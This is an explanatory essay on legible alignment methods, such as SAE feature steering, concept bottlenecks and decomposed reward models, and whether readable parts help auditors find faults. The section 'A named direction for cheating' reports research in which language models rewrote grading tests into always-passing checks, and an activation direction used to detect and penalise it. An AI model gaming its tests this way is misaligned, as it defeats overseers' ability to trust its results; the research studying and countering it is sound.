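# Does making an alignment method legible help anyone catch its failures?

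## What is a legible alignment method, and what would count as helping?

A legible alignment method changes an AI model's behaviour through parts that have names or descriptions a person can read. Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Developers usually do this by training the model further, which adjusts billions of internal numbers at once, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by looking at those numbers. The readable parts of a legible method might be a control labelled with a topic, a list of medical findings that the model produces between an x-ray and a diagnosis, or a score split into helpfulness and length. Advocates of these methods expect people who can read such parts to catch faults they would otherwise miss. This is plausible, but it has to be tested on the people (and, increasingly, the AI agents) who do the checking,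 because they may still miss faults even when every label is accurate.

### Language models, reward models and features

Given a passage, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a very large body of writing. Each layer of the model also computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation as a summary of the token and its context.

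A model that continues text well is not yet a good assistant, so developers add alignment training. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to reproduce those choices as scores, and then train the language model towards answers that score highly. In a standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. An ordinary reward model outputs only a score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that a developer cannot tell from this number whether it reflects human values or some spurious pattern in the comparisons.

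Activations are just as unreadable in their raw form. Researchers make them partly readable by looking for features, which are directions in the space of activations that respond to a recognisable kind of content, such as computer code or flattery. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025), the SAEs had roughly 70 to 130 features active at a time, out of many thousands. Another language model usually labels each feature by reading passages that activate it and writing a short description. The label describes where the feature is active. It doesn't describe what happens when somebody turns the feature up, which Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) treats as an open question.

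An auditor, finally, is a person or AI agent who investigates a model for problems that nobody has pointed out in advance.

### Three families of legible method

Feature steering changes the activation directly. To turn a feature up, a developer adds a multiple of its direction d to the activation x, giving x + λd, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ turns the feature down. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic put a version of its Claude model online for 24 hours with the feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. When users asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Ferrao and colleagues use the same mechanism to make a language model's answers fit human preferences better. They leave the model unchanged and train a small add-on network to choose which features to turn up or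 down.

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which a model's prediction must pass. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. The first half of the model estimates ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second half computes the grade from those ten estimates alone. If a radiologist realises that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, they can correct that estimate and the model will recompute the grade. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied the idea to text. Madsen and colleagues have since trained a language model, Steerling-8B, on a library of more than 33,000 concepts, with a separate channel for information the concepts don't capture.

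Readable reward models break the score into parts. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Anyone who sees that split can suspect a bias towards long answers and, if the parts are adjustable, base the score on helpfulness alone. The paper's own model predicts 19 separate ratings and weights them according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues use SAE features as the parts, and the score is a sum of feature strengths, each multiplied by a weight that a developer can edit. A method can also combine families. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a reward model that scores answers through concepts such as helpfulness and correctness.

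### The case for readable parts

Ferrao and colleagues argue that when RLHF produces a model that flatters its users, developers struggle to find the root cause because the new habit and the old abilities sit in the same parameters. Advocates of legible methods say that readable parts would let developers inspect the change. In Ferrao and colleagues' experiment, switching off the add-on's control over features for style and formatting nearly doubled the smaller model's training loss (a measure of misfit to human preferences), from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its control over features for things like honesty and safety raised the loss only to 2.63. This suggests that preference training had rewarded style and formatting far more than qualities like honesty and safety. The finding concerns the add-on, though, and applies to ordinary training only if ordinary training responds to the same pressures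 in the same way.

The next claim is that people can correct what they can read. Anthropic calls steering a "precise, surgical change", in contrast to fine-tuning, which it says produces another black box. Zhang and colleagues make a more exact claim about reward models, that editing the weight on one feature doesn't change the score of any answer in which that feature is inactive.

People can also contest a decision when they can see the grounds for it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the classic statement of this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of defendants get a score based on at least one error, and neither they nor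 the judge can trace its effect. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is, an omission a judge could see at once in a transparent model. Rudin also reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, rival algorithms differed by at most 1% in accuracy, but being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

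That is real fault-finding and deserves weight, but it comes from sparse models with meaningful inputs. Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules, and Rudin ties readability to the handful of items a person can hold in mind at once. A language model with 33,000 named concepts is readable in a much weaker sense, since nobody will read all of it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, still want auditors, certifiers and insurers to rely on readable internals as evidence about large models. They also warn of "explanation theater", compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny.

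### Legible interventions and reading tools

Many experiments that people cite in favour of legibility test reading tools rather than legible interventions. A legible intervention is a change to the model, built from named parts, while a reading tool tries to describe the model without changing it. For example, the reward model of Zhang and colleagues is legible because it computes its score as a sum whose terms are labelled features. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) is a reading tool that estimates which internal components raised or lowered the score in reward models that were not built to be readable.

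Rudin objects to outside descriptions of a model in general, because one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Madsen and colleagues object to particular tools, such as the probe, a small classifier that looks for a concept in the model's activations. A probe can find a concept with perfect accuracy even if the model never uses it. In their own bottleneck, the model's score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that belongs to no concept.

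Exact addition doesn't guarantee that a concept's description is accurate, as Madsen and colleagues explain. They define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads, and the arithmetic applies only to the variable. If a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender, every calculation with it is still correct, but the label is incomplete. Researchers call this leakage, and a reader who trusts the label has no reason to look for it.

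Feature steering is a mixed case. Developers know exactly which direction they added to the activation, but the name of that direction comes from an SAE, a reading tool trained on a finished, opaque model. When auditors use an SAE to find a fault in an ordinary model, their success is evidence that the SAE works as a reading tool, but only indirect evidence about whether aligning a model through named parts would have made the fault easier to find.

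### Five things readability might give

A developer might not know that a reward model favours long answers. A readable breakdown of the scores might make her feel that she understands the model. It might help her predict which of two new answers will score higher. It might help her detect that something is wrong, or diagnose the problem by tracing it to length. It might also help her repair the model, if she can lower the weight on length and the fault goes away without a new one replacing it.

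Detecting, diagnosing and repairing a fault are different things, and one can easily happen without another. A user who complains of rambling answers has detected the fault but not diagnosed it. A developer who retrains the model on fresh comparisons may repair it without learning the cause. People can also feel that they understand without having detected, diagnosed or repaired anything.

Published evaluations often measure one of the five but are treated as evidence of another. Sun and colleagues write that their method lets users identify harmful content. In the human study of their text classifier, raters scored from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matched the passages that activated it and chose the better of two explanations, but they didn't have to find any faults. Koh and colleagues showed that accuracy rises when wrong concept values are replaced with correct ones, but they simulated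 the corrections, whereas a radiologist would first have to notice which value was wrong.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives the most complete case, in which researchers detected, diagnosed and repaired a problem nobody had known about. They trained programs to play the video game *Pong* with decisions that pass through named objects and relations, such as distance and speed. The computer opponent in *Pong* always follows the ball, and the researchers discovered that a program can learn to place its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle and paying little attention to the ball. They corrected this by removing the relation between the two paddles from the list of concepts. But the people who found the fault had built the method, and no second team looked for the same fault in an ordinary program.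 There was also a simpler way to detect it, which was to hide the opponent, because an ordinary program then fails even to catch the ball. That test doesn't show why the program fails, so the named concepts were probably most useful for diagnosis.

### Real tasks and stand-ins

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain why anyone would want readability for safety at all. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so testing alone never finishes the job, and an explanation may expose a gap that the tests missed. They then sort evaluations into three levels:

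- In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the experimenter counts whether they make fewer errors.
- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would alter it.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal measure, such as how few parts an explanation has, stands in for its quality.

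The ratings that Sun and colleagues collected belong to the middle level of this scale. Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improves as their models grow, relying mainly on measures from the lowest level, such as how accurately the model predicts concepts and how much of its output passes through them. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but those experiments are scarce. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, notes that researchers in that field rarely use application-grounded evaluation because it takes so much time and fits only one application.

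Auditing is also hard to test, because the experimenter must know the right answer to score an auditor, and readability matters most where nobody knows it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that stand-in tasks are largely unavoidable here. The paper tests whether a tool helps an AI agent predict how a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, and concedes that anyone with access to the model could make the change and see the result. Auditing games, in which experimenters plant a fault for auditors to find, are also stand-ins, though they are closer to real auditing.

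### Uplift and its price

The quantity to measure is uplift, which is an auditor's success rate with a tool minus the success rate without it. Uplift can mislead. Suppose auditors examine 200 models, 100 faulty and 100 sound, and flag the ones they think are faulty. One group has labels on the models' parts, and an equally skilled group does not.

| | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
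|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 89% |
| With labels | 46 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 75% |

Detection rises by 6 points, but false alarms triple. The group with labels raised 16 more flags than the first group, of which 6 were right and 10 wrong. If the first group had picked 16 more models at random from the 155 it had passed, 60 of which are faulty, it would also have flagged about 6 faulty models and 10 sound ones. The labels made the auditors flag more models without making them better at telling faulty models from sound ones, so the detection figure alone would make the labels look more helpful than they were.

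When faults are rare, a larger share of the follow-up work goes to false flags. Among 1,000 models of which 10 are faulty, the same rates give about 54 flags without labels, of which about 4 are correct, and about 153 flags with labels, of which about 5 are correct.

A fair test of readability needs a comparison group that does the same task without the readable parts, and it should count false alarms as well as the failures caught. It should also compare readability with a quick alternative, such as spending an extra hour reading the model's transcripts or running a simple behavioural test like hiding the opponent in *Pong*, because labels can be better than nothing and still be a poor use of an auditor's time.

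## Does naming the feature being steered reveal the side effects?

Naming a feature mostly doesn't reveal the side effects of steering it, because the label describes the text that activates the feature, while the side effects depend on how the rest of the model responds when somebody turns it up. Researchers have generally learned about side effects by running the steered model and measuring what changed. Names have been more useful afterwards, for explaining those changes.

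### How steering works, step by step

Developers record a model's activations at one layer while it reads a large body of text, then train an SAE on the recordings. Ferrao and colleagues give the usual training goal as minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + c‖f‖₁, where x is the original activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, f is the list of feature strengths and c is a constant. The sum is small when the reconstruction is accurate and uses few features, but it doesn't measure what the model will write next.

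Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly an activation turns the feature on, and a decoder direction, which the feature contributes when the SAE reconstructs the activation. Labels describe only the encoder side. Researchers often score a label by having a language model use it to predict which unseen passages will activate the feature, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* A label can score perfectly on this test even if no one has steered with the feature.

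The developer then picks a feature, often because its label matches the goal, and steers by adding its decoder direction d at strength α, which changes the activation from h to h + αd. Suppose a later layer computes how confident the answer should sound by taking the dot product of the activation with some direction w (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). Steering changes this dot product from w·h to w·h + α(w·d). If α is 8 and w·d is 0.15, it rises by 1.2. The label isn't part of this calculation, so the increase would be the same even if the feature were called "legal terminology" or "French cooking" and the name were accurate.

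A dot product of 0.15 is small. If both directions have length 1, they are about 81 degrees apart and nearly unrelated, but a strong push along d still moves the reading noticeably. Some overlap is unavoidable because an SAE has more features than the activation has dimensions, and a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Real layers are more complicated than a single dot product, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses the formula as an approximation for small changes. Duan expects a feature to cause more disturbance when its direction overlaps with many of the directions that later layers respond to.

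### Anthropic's 2024 study of social bias

In October 2024, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features chosen from millions. Most of the features had labels related to social bias or politics. The researchers tested each steered version on two knowledge tests, a benchmark called BBQ that measures nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, the model kept most of its knowledge at strengths between −5 and 5, and its accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

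Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, give an example of steering too strongly. They turned up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" and had the model complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5 it used "she" and added that nursing is a historically female profession. At strength 12 it wrote about men in elementary school teaching instead of the nurse.

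The same feature had surprising effects within the safe range. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although a reader of the label might expect more awareness of gender bias to reduce it. The age bias score also rose, by 13%, although the feature doesn't particularly respond to text about age. A feature labelled as pro-life increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%.

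Behavioural tests revealed all of this. The researchers found the effects on age and immigration because they ran every evaluation on every feature, including pairs that the labels gave them no reason to connect. They would have missed any effect their handful of evaluations didn't cover. They concluded that there is no inherent reason for the contexts that activate a feature to match its effect on the output.

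Some features had the effects their labels suggested. Turning up features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives lowered bias scores on all nine of BBQ's dimensions. With the multiple-perspectives feature at strength 5, age bias fell by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the benchmark. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly. A later paper, *Shifting Perspectives* by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, reports an average improvement of 12.8% on BBQ from steering directions tuned separately for each kind of bias. They computed those directions from benchmark questions, however, so the result shows that steering can reduce bias but provides little evidence about SAE labels.

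Written instructions can have side effects too. Durmus and colleagues gave the model instructions about abortion that never mentioned immigration. It picked anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to be generally supportive of abortion rights, and 51.45% when told to be generally opposed to abortion. A reader might have guessed that difference, since the two opinions often go together, but few would have guessed that an instruction to support abortion rights *strongly* would produce 40.85%. Although an instruction in plain English is about as readable as an intervention can be, people still had to test the model to learn what it did.

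### Do labels at least pick out features that work?

A developer might accept side effects if the label were a good guide to the main effect. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is, using 500 concepts at each of four layers in two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the labels of SAE features, steered with those features, and had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

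SAE steering averaged 0.165, while prompting the model to include the concept averaged 0.894 and did better than SAE steering on the same concept about 94% of the time. About the simplest method, steering with the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept, scored 0.239. Stronger steering made the answers follow instructions less well, whichever method produced the direction.

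Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept in a set of examples. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Poor labels can't explain the low steering score with the new features, because the researchers had checked that these features responded to the right text. They do attribute part of the low scores overall to poor labels, since the automatic labels they used tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

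In the main reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that some features mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly influence the output, and few do both. One of their examples is a feature in an early layer that responds to the word "primary". Steering with it moderately had no recognisable effect, and steering with it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a feature in a later layer that promotes the word "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

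To find features of the useful kind, Arad and colleagues turn each one up on a neutral prompt and check whether the words its decoder direction points towards become more likely. Filtering features this way raised the scores on two layers of the larger Gemma model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| SAE features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
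| SAE features, rerun without a filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, strictest filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is right relative to the original AxBench scores. Against their own rerun, the filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter. The result still matters because it brings SAE steering up to the level of methods that need labelled examples, and it means that AxBench's first scores underestimated SAEs. It doesn't show that the labels are reliable, because the filter works by changing the model and looking at the output.

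Wang, Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training 90 SAEs of different designs. SAEs with more accurate labels were somewhat better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that in a random pair, the SAE with better labels would also steer better about 65% of the time. The researchers then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised steering scores by 52.52% over Arad and colleagues' filter, and the correlation with label accuracy disappeared. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, and suggests including similar features that the usual ranking leaves out.

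Better selection can't help much if a feature has no single effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the model's word probabilities. They rarely found one consistent change per feature. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, tended to have a small family of related effects. Features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had widely varying effects, probably because the word to be copied was different each time. Even if such a feature were correctly labeled and mattered to the output, a developer would not know what turning it up would do in the next conversation.

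### Measuring side effects directly

AxBench mainly measures whether steering does what the developer wanted. Several teams have since measured steering's other effects. In an early study, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers amplified features that made the small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more requests. The model also began refusing safe requests, which they might have expected given the intervention's purpose. Its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell too, and refusals don't explain the drop, because the model never refused a benchmark question.

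*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five steering methods on three open models, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas of safety. The methods derive their directions from contrasting examples rather than SAEs, but each direction is still named in the sense that its makers know what it is for. Steering barely affected reasoning. Social behaviours, such as flattery and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable and got worse by up to 76%.

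The best evidence for judging names comes from cases where the name stayed the same but the side effects changed. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers up to 28% to the left and another's up to 25% to the right. In Llama-3.1-8B alone, two methods each produced a direction for reducing claims that had no support anywhere. One direction also made the model contradict the supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often. Someone who knew only that both were meant to reduce hallucination could not have told them apart.

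Siu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that doesn't require naming the feature. They discarded any steering setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary, harmless prompts. Without this filter, steering reduced hallucination more, but side effects often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases also reduced side effects, but didn't eliminate them.

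In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a description reveals side effects. They defined 67 behaviours, such as being concise or admitting uncertainty, and steered three open models towards each behaviour they could reliably control. A language model then scored about 128,000 answers per steered model for all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas steering in a random direction moved scores by about 0.007. Ong and colleagues also cite earlier findings that steering for harmless qualities can weaken a model's refusals.

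They then tried to predict the side effects from the written definitions alone, assuming that steering a behaviour mostly affects behaviours with similar definitions. The predicted ranking hardly matched the measured one, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. One reason is that side effects often run in only one direction. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. No measure of similarity between two definitions can capture this, because it gives the same number in both directions.

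A thoughtful person might predict side effects better than a similarity score does. About 64% of the variation in side effects came from a single pattern, in which answers became either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer. Someone who knew this could guess that steering for initiative would also produce longer explanations. The correlations show that the wording of the definitions is a poor guide to side effects, but the study had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show how well an experienced developer would do.

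Ong and colleagues had more success using the model's activations. Using only unsteered text, they estimated how a change at one layer affects a layer four or five later, and trained a probe for each behaviour at that later layer. They then multiplied the steering direction through both steps to forecast the side effects, which adds one stage to the α(w·d) calculation. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be strongest, the forecast got the direction of the change right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of the effects.

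Duan did something similar for SAE features, using 300 features from each of four open models. Simple statistics, such as how crowded the dictionary is around a feature's direction, helped predict which features would have steady effects and disturb few other features. The best predictor varied by model, and the features Duan predicted to be cleanest were clearly better on both counts only in GPT-2-small, a model from 2019.

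These forecasts are a point in favour of steering, because a developer can calculate them before she uses a direction. But the calculation uses the numbers in d, so it would work equally well if nobody had named the direction.

### What readable parts showed about preference training

The best case for naming features comes from Ferrao and colleagues. Their add-on network relied far more on style features than on features such as honesty when fitting human preferences. The pattern is weaker in Gemma-2-9B, the larger of their two models. Removing its style features raised training loss from 2.46 to 3.21, even though there were fewer of them, while removing its honesty and safety features raised it to 2.67.

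The add-on also changed the mix of active features. The share related to style rose by about 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, while the share related to honesty, safety and similar ideas fell by about 44% and 54%. Ferrao and colleagues interpret this as a strategy of suppressing alignment concepts in favour of style. The shift towards style is better supported than the suppression, because these are shares of a total and a larger share for style leaves less for everything else. If all other categories shrank by the same proportion, the rise in style alone would cut each one's share by about 37% in the smaller model, which accounts for most of the 44% fall. In the larger model it would cut them by about 34%, which leaves more of the 54% fall unexplained.

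The names also guided a repair. The researchers trained new add-ons that could not touch the style features, and measured the results on ordinary benchmarks. For the larger model, the scores in per cent were:

| Version of the model | School maths | Truthfulness | Preferred over reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.73 | 61.02 | 34.71 |
| With the add-on | 0.00 | 62.08 | 0.20 |
| With the add-on, no style features | 18.57 | 62.80 | 5.57 |
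| Ordinary preference training | 77.78 | 59.4 | – |

Benchmarks showed that the add-on wiped out the model's ability to solve school maths problems and left its open-ended answers nearly worthless. The researchers list the ten features that the add-on strengthened most in this model, including French instructions, medical statistics and software licences, and nobody reading that list would conclude that the model could no longer do arithmetic. After the benchmarks had shown the damage, the labels suggested a cause, and removing the style features recovered part of what was lost. The repair wasn't dependable, though. In the smaller model it raised truthfulness from 56.10 to 60.13 but reduced the maths score from 7.05 to 1.97.

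The table also supports the earlier caution about applying findings from the add-on to ordinary preference training, since ordinary training left the larger model's maths intact. The narrower finding, that preference data reward style, added detail to a problem people already knew about. Ferrao and colleagues cite earlier observations that style strongly influences chatbot rankings. They also used a language model to sort features into style and alignment by reading the labels, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators.

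### A named direction for cheating

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task, is a more serious failure than overusing bullet points. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the tests that graded their code. At first the models wrote replacement tests that their own code couldn't pass. They then went back to trying to solve the problems for a while. When that earned too little reward, they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with statements that always succeeded.

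Wu and Tang looked for signs of this in the models' activations. They wrote 80 pairs of contrasting sentences for each of three concepts, shortcut, deception and evaluation awareness. In one sentence of a shortcut pair, a speaker plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures. In the other, the speaker plans to fix the underlying problem. For each concept, they used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence as a direction. As cheating spread during training, activations moved along the shortcut direction. A cheating attempt had a higher shortcut score than an honest one 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51% to 57%. The deception direction tracked cheating much less closely than the shortcut direction.

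This is good evidence that the direction measures something related to cheating, especially since none of the sentences was about programming, but not that it found cheating that behavioural tests had missed. Wu and Tang chose this set-up because anyone can see whether a model has rewritten its tests, and they used that visible evidence to decide which attempts counted as cheating. They also acknowledge that taking away the models' permission to edit the tests would generally be simpler.

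The direction was more useful as a way to change training. Wu and Tang used it as a legible intervention by reducing the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores. The rate of cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other. When a language model read the attempts and penalised those that looked like cheating, the rates were 31.6% and 23.6%. The named direction therefore did modestly better than a sensible alternative that used only visible behaviour, but the comparison doesn't show that it caught any individual attempt that the language model missed. To find that out, researchers would need cases of cheating where the code looks honest, and an independent way to know that cheating had happened.

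## Do people notice when a concept bottleneck goes wrong?

People notice some of a concept bottleneck's mistakes but miss most of them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), participants who could correct a model's concepts changed 22% of the wrong values in one task and 33% in another, even though each case had only six concepts. This is disappointing because a bottleneck ought to be easier to check than a steered feature. If the model labels a bird's chest as striped, for example, a person can look at the bird. Bottlenecks can also fail in a way that looking won't reveal, because the number behind a concept can carry information that the concept's name leaves out.

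### How a bottleneck works and what a correction repairs

Koh and colleagues write the model as y = f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into a list of concept values and f turns the list into an answer y. Developers can train the two halves in three ways:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, which human annotators supply.
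- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- In joint training, both halves learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets the model sacrifice accurate concepts for accurate answers.

The choice of training scheme made little difference to accuracy on knee x-rays. On photographs of 200 bird species, which the model describes with 112 concepts, joint training misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with about 24% for the other two schemes and 17.5% for an ordinary model. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings but tends to be less accurate, because f is trained on true concept values and then used on predicted ones.

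To correct a concept, a person overwrites one value in the list and f computes a new answer. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values, the typical error in the grade fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In one jointly trained x-ray model with a small λ, however, replacing the concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. Correcting a concept also doesn't change g, which can make the same mistake on the next x-ray.

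Koh and colleagues took the true concept values from the dataset's records. Finding the wrong values by eye would have been laborious for the bird photographs. The jointly trained model got about 3% of concept values wrong, or three or four out of 112 on a typical photograph.

Several later papers take the same shortcut, even when they call it human intervention. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a concept from the image's true class to the caption that the model classifies, although someone who knew the true class wouldn't need the model. This raises accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often gets wrong. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates corrections only on images already known to be misclassified, so nobody has to find the errors. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the value of every concept that the records list as present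 in a bird photograph. Accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, a net gain of 388 correct answers, but the intervention also changed 9.92% of the answers that had been right, or about 440.

### How a value can carry more than its name

Leakage is one reason true information can spoil a right answer. Suppose a model that distinguishes leopards from cheetahs uses the concept "has spots". Both animals have spots, so the concept shouldn't help. But g gives leopards a score of 0.61 and cheetahs 0.64. A reader who treats any score above 0.5 as a yes sees the correct value for both animals, while the final layer uses the exact score. If it computes 100 × (score − 0.625), it gets −1.5 for a leopard and +1.5 for a cheetah, which the logistic function converts to an 18% and an 82% probability of "cheetah". The model gets both animals right and shows "has spots: yes" as its reason, although having spots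 can't distinguish them.

Suppose the reader confirms the spots by setting the value to 1. The final layer then computes 37.5 for either animal and classifies both as cheetahs with near certainty. The reader's input is accurate, but it changes a correct answer into a wrong one.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c), the amount by which the exact scores ĉ reduce uncertainty about the answer y once the yes-or-no values c are known. With equal numbers of leopards and cheetahs, "yes" leaves one bit of uncertainty about which animal it is. The exact score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit, the maximum for two equally common classes.

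Real models leak information too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) compared x-ray models trained with a single concept each with a model given that concept's true value. For one of the ten concepts, the model given the true value had an error of 0.78, while the jointly trained bottleneck had an error of 0.45. The concept's true value alone couldn't produce an error that low, so the bottleneck must have passed other information through the same number. The independent and sequential versions had errors of 0.79 and 0.75, which suggests that joint training caused the leak.

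In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) then showed that sequential training can also leak. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so a model that used only the correct values would be right half the time, but theirs was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a 4" depends on how much an image resembles a 4, which happens to differ between the odd and even digits that remain.

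This matters because an auditor may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct display. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from a concept called "increased tremors". If the concept's value is a strong predictor, an auditor might conclude that tremors are strongly linked to the disease in the data, when some of the predictive power comes from other information the value encodes.

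### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to give the final layer only a yes or no for each concept, called a hard concept. The final layer would then receive the same input for the leopard and the cheetah, so the model would have to guess. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much worse this performs on bird photographs. They also tried predicting hard concepts one after another, so that g can use earlier predictions (an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales). The last column is the time per pass through the data multiplied by the number of passes.

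| Model | All concepts right | Species right | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, joint training (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% | 2.1 hours |
| Hard concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 4.6 hours |

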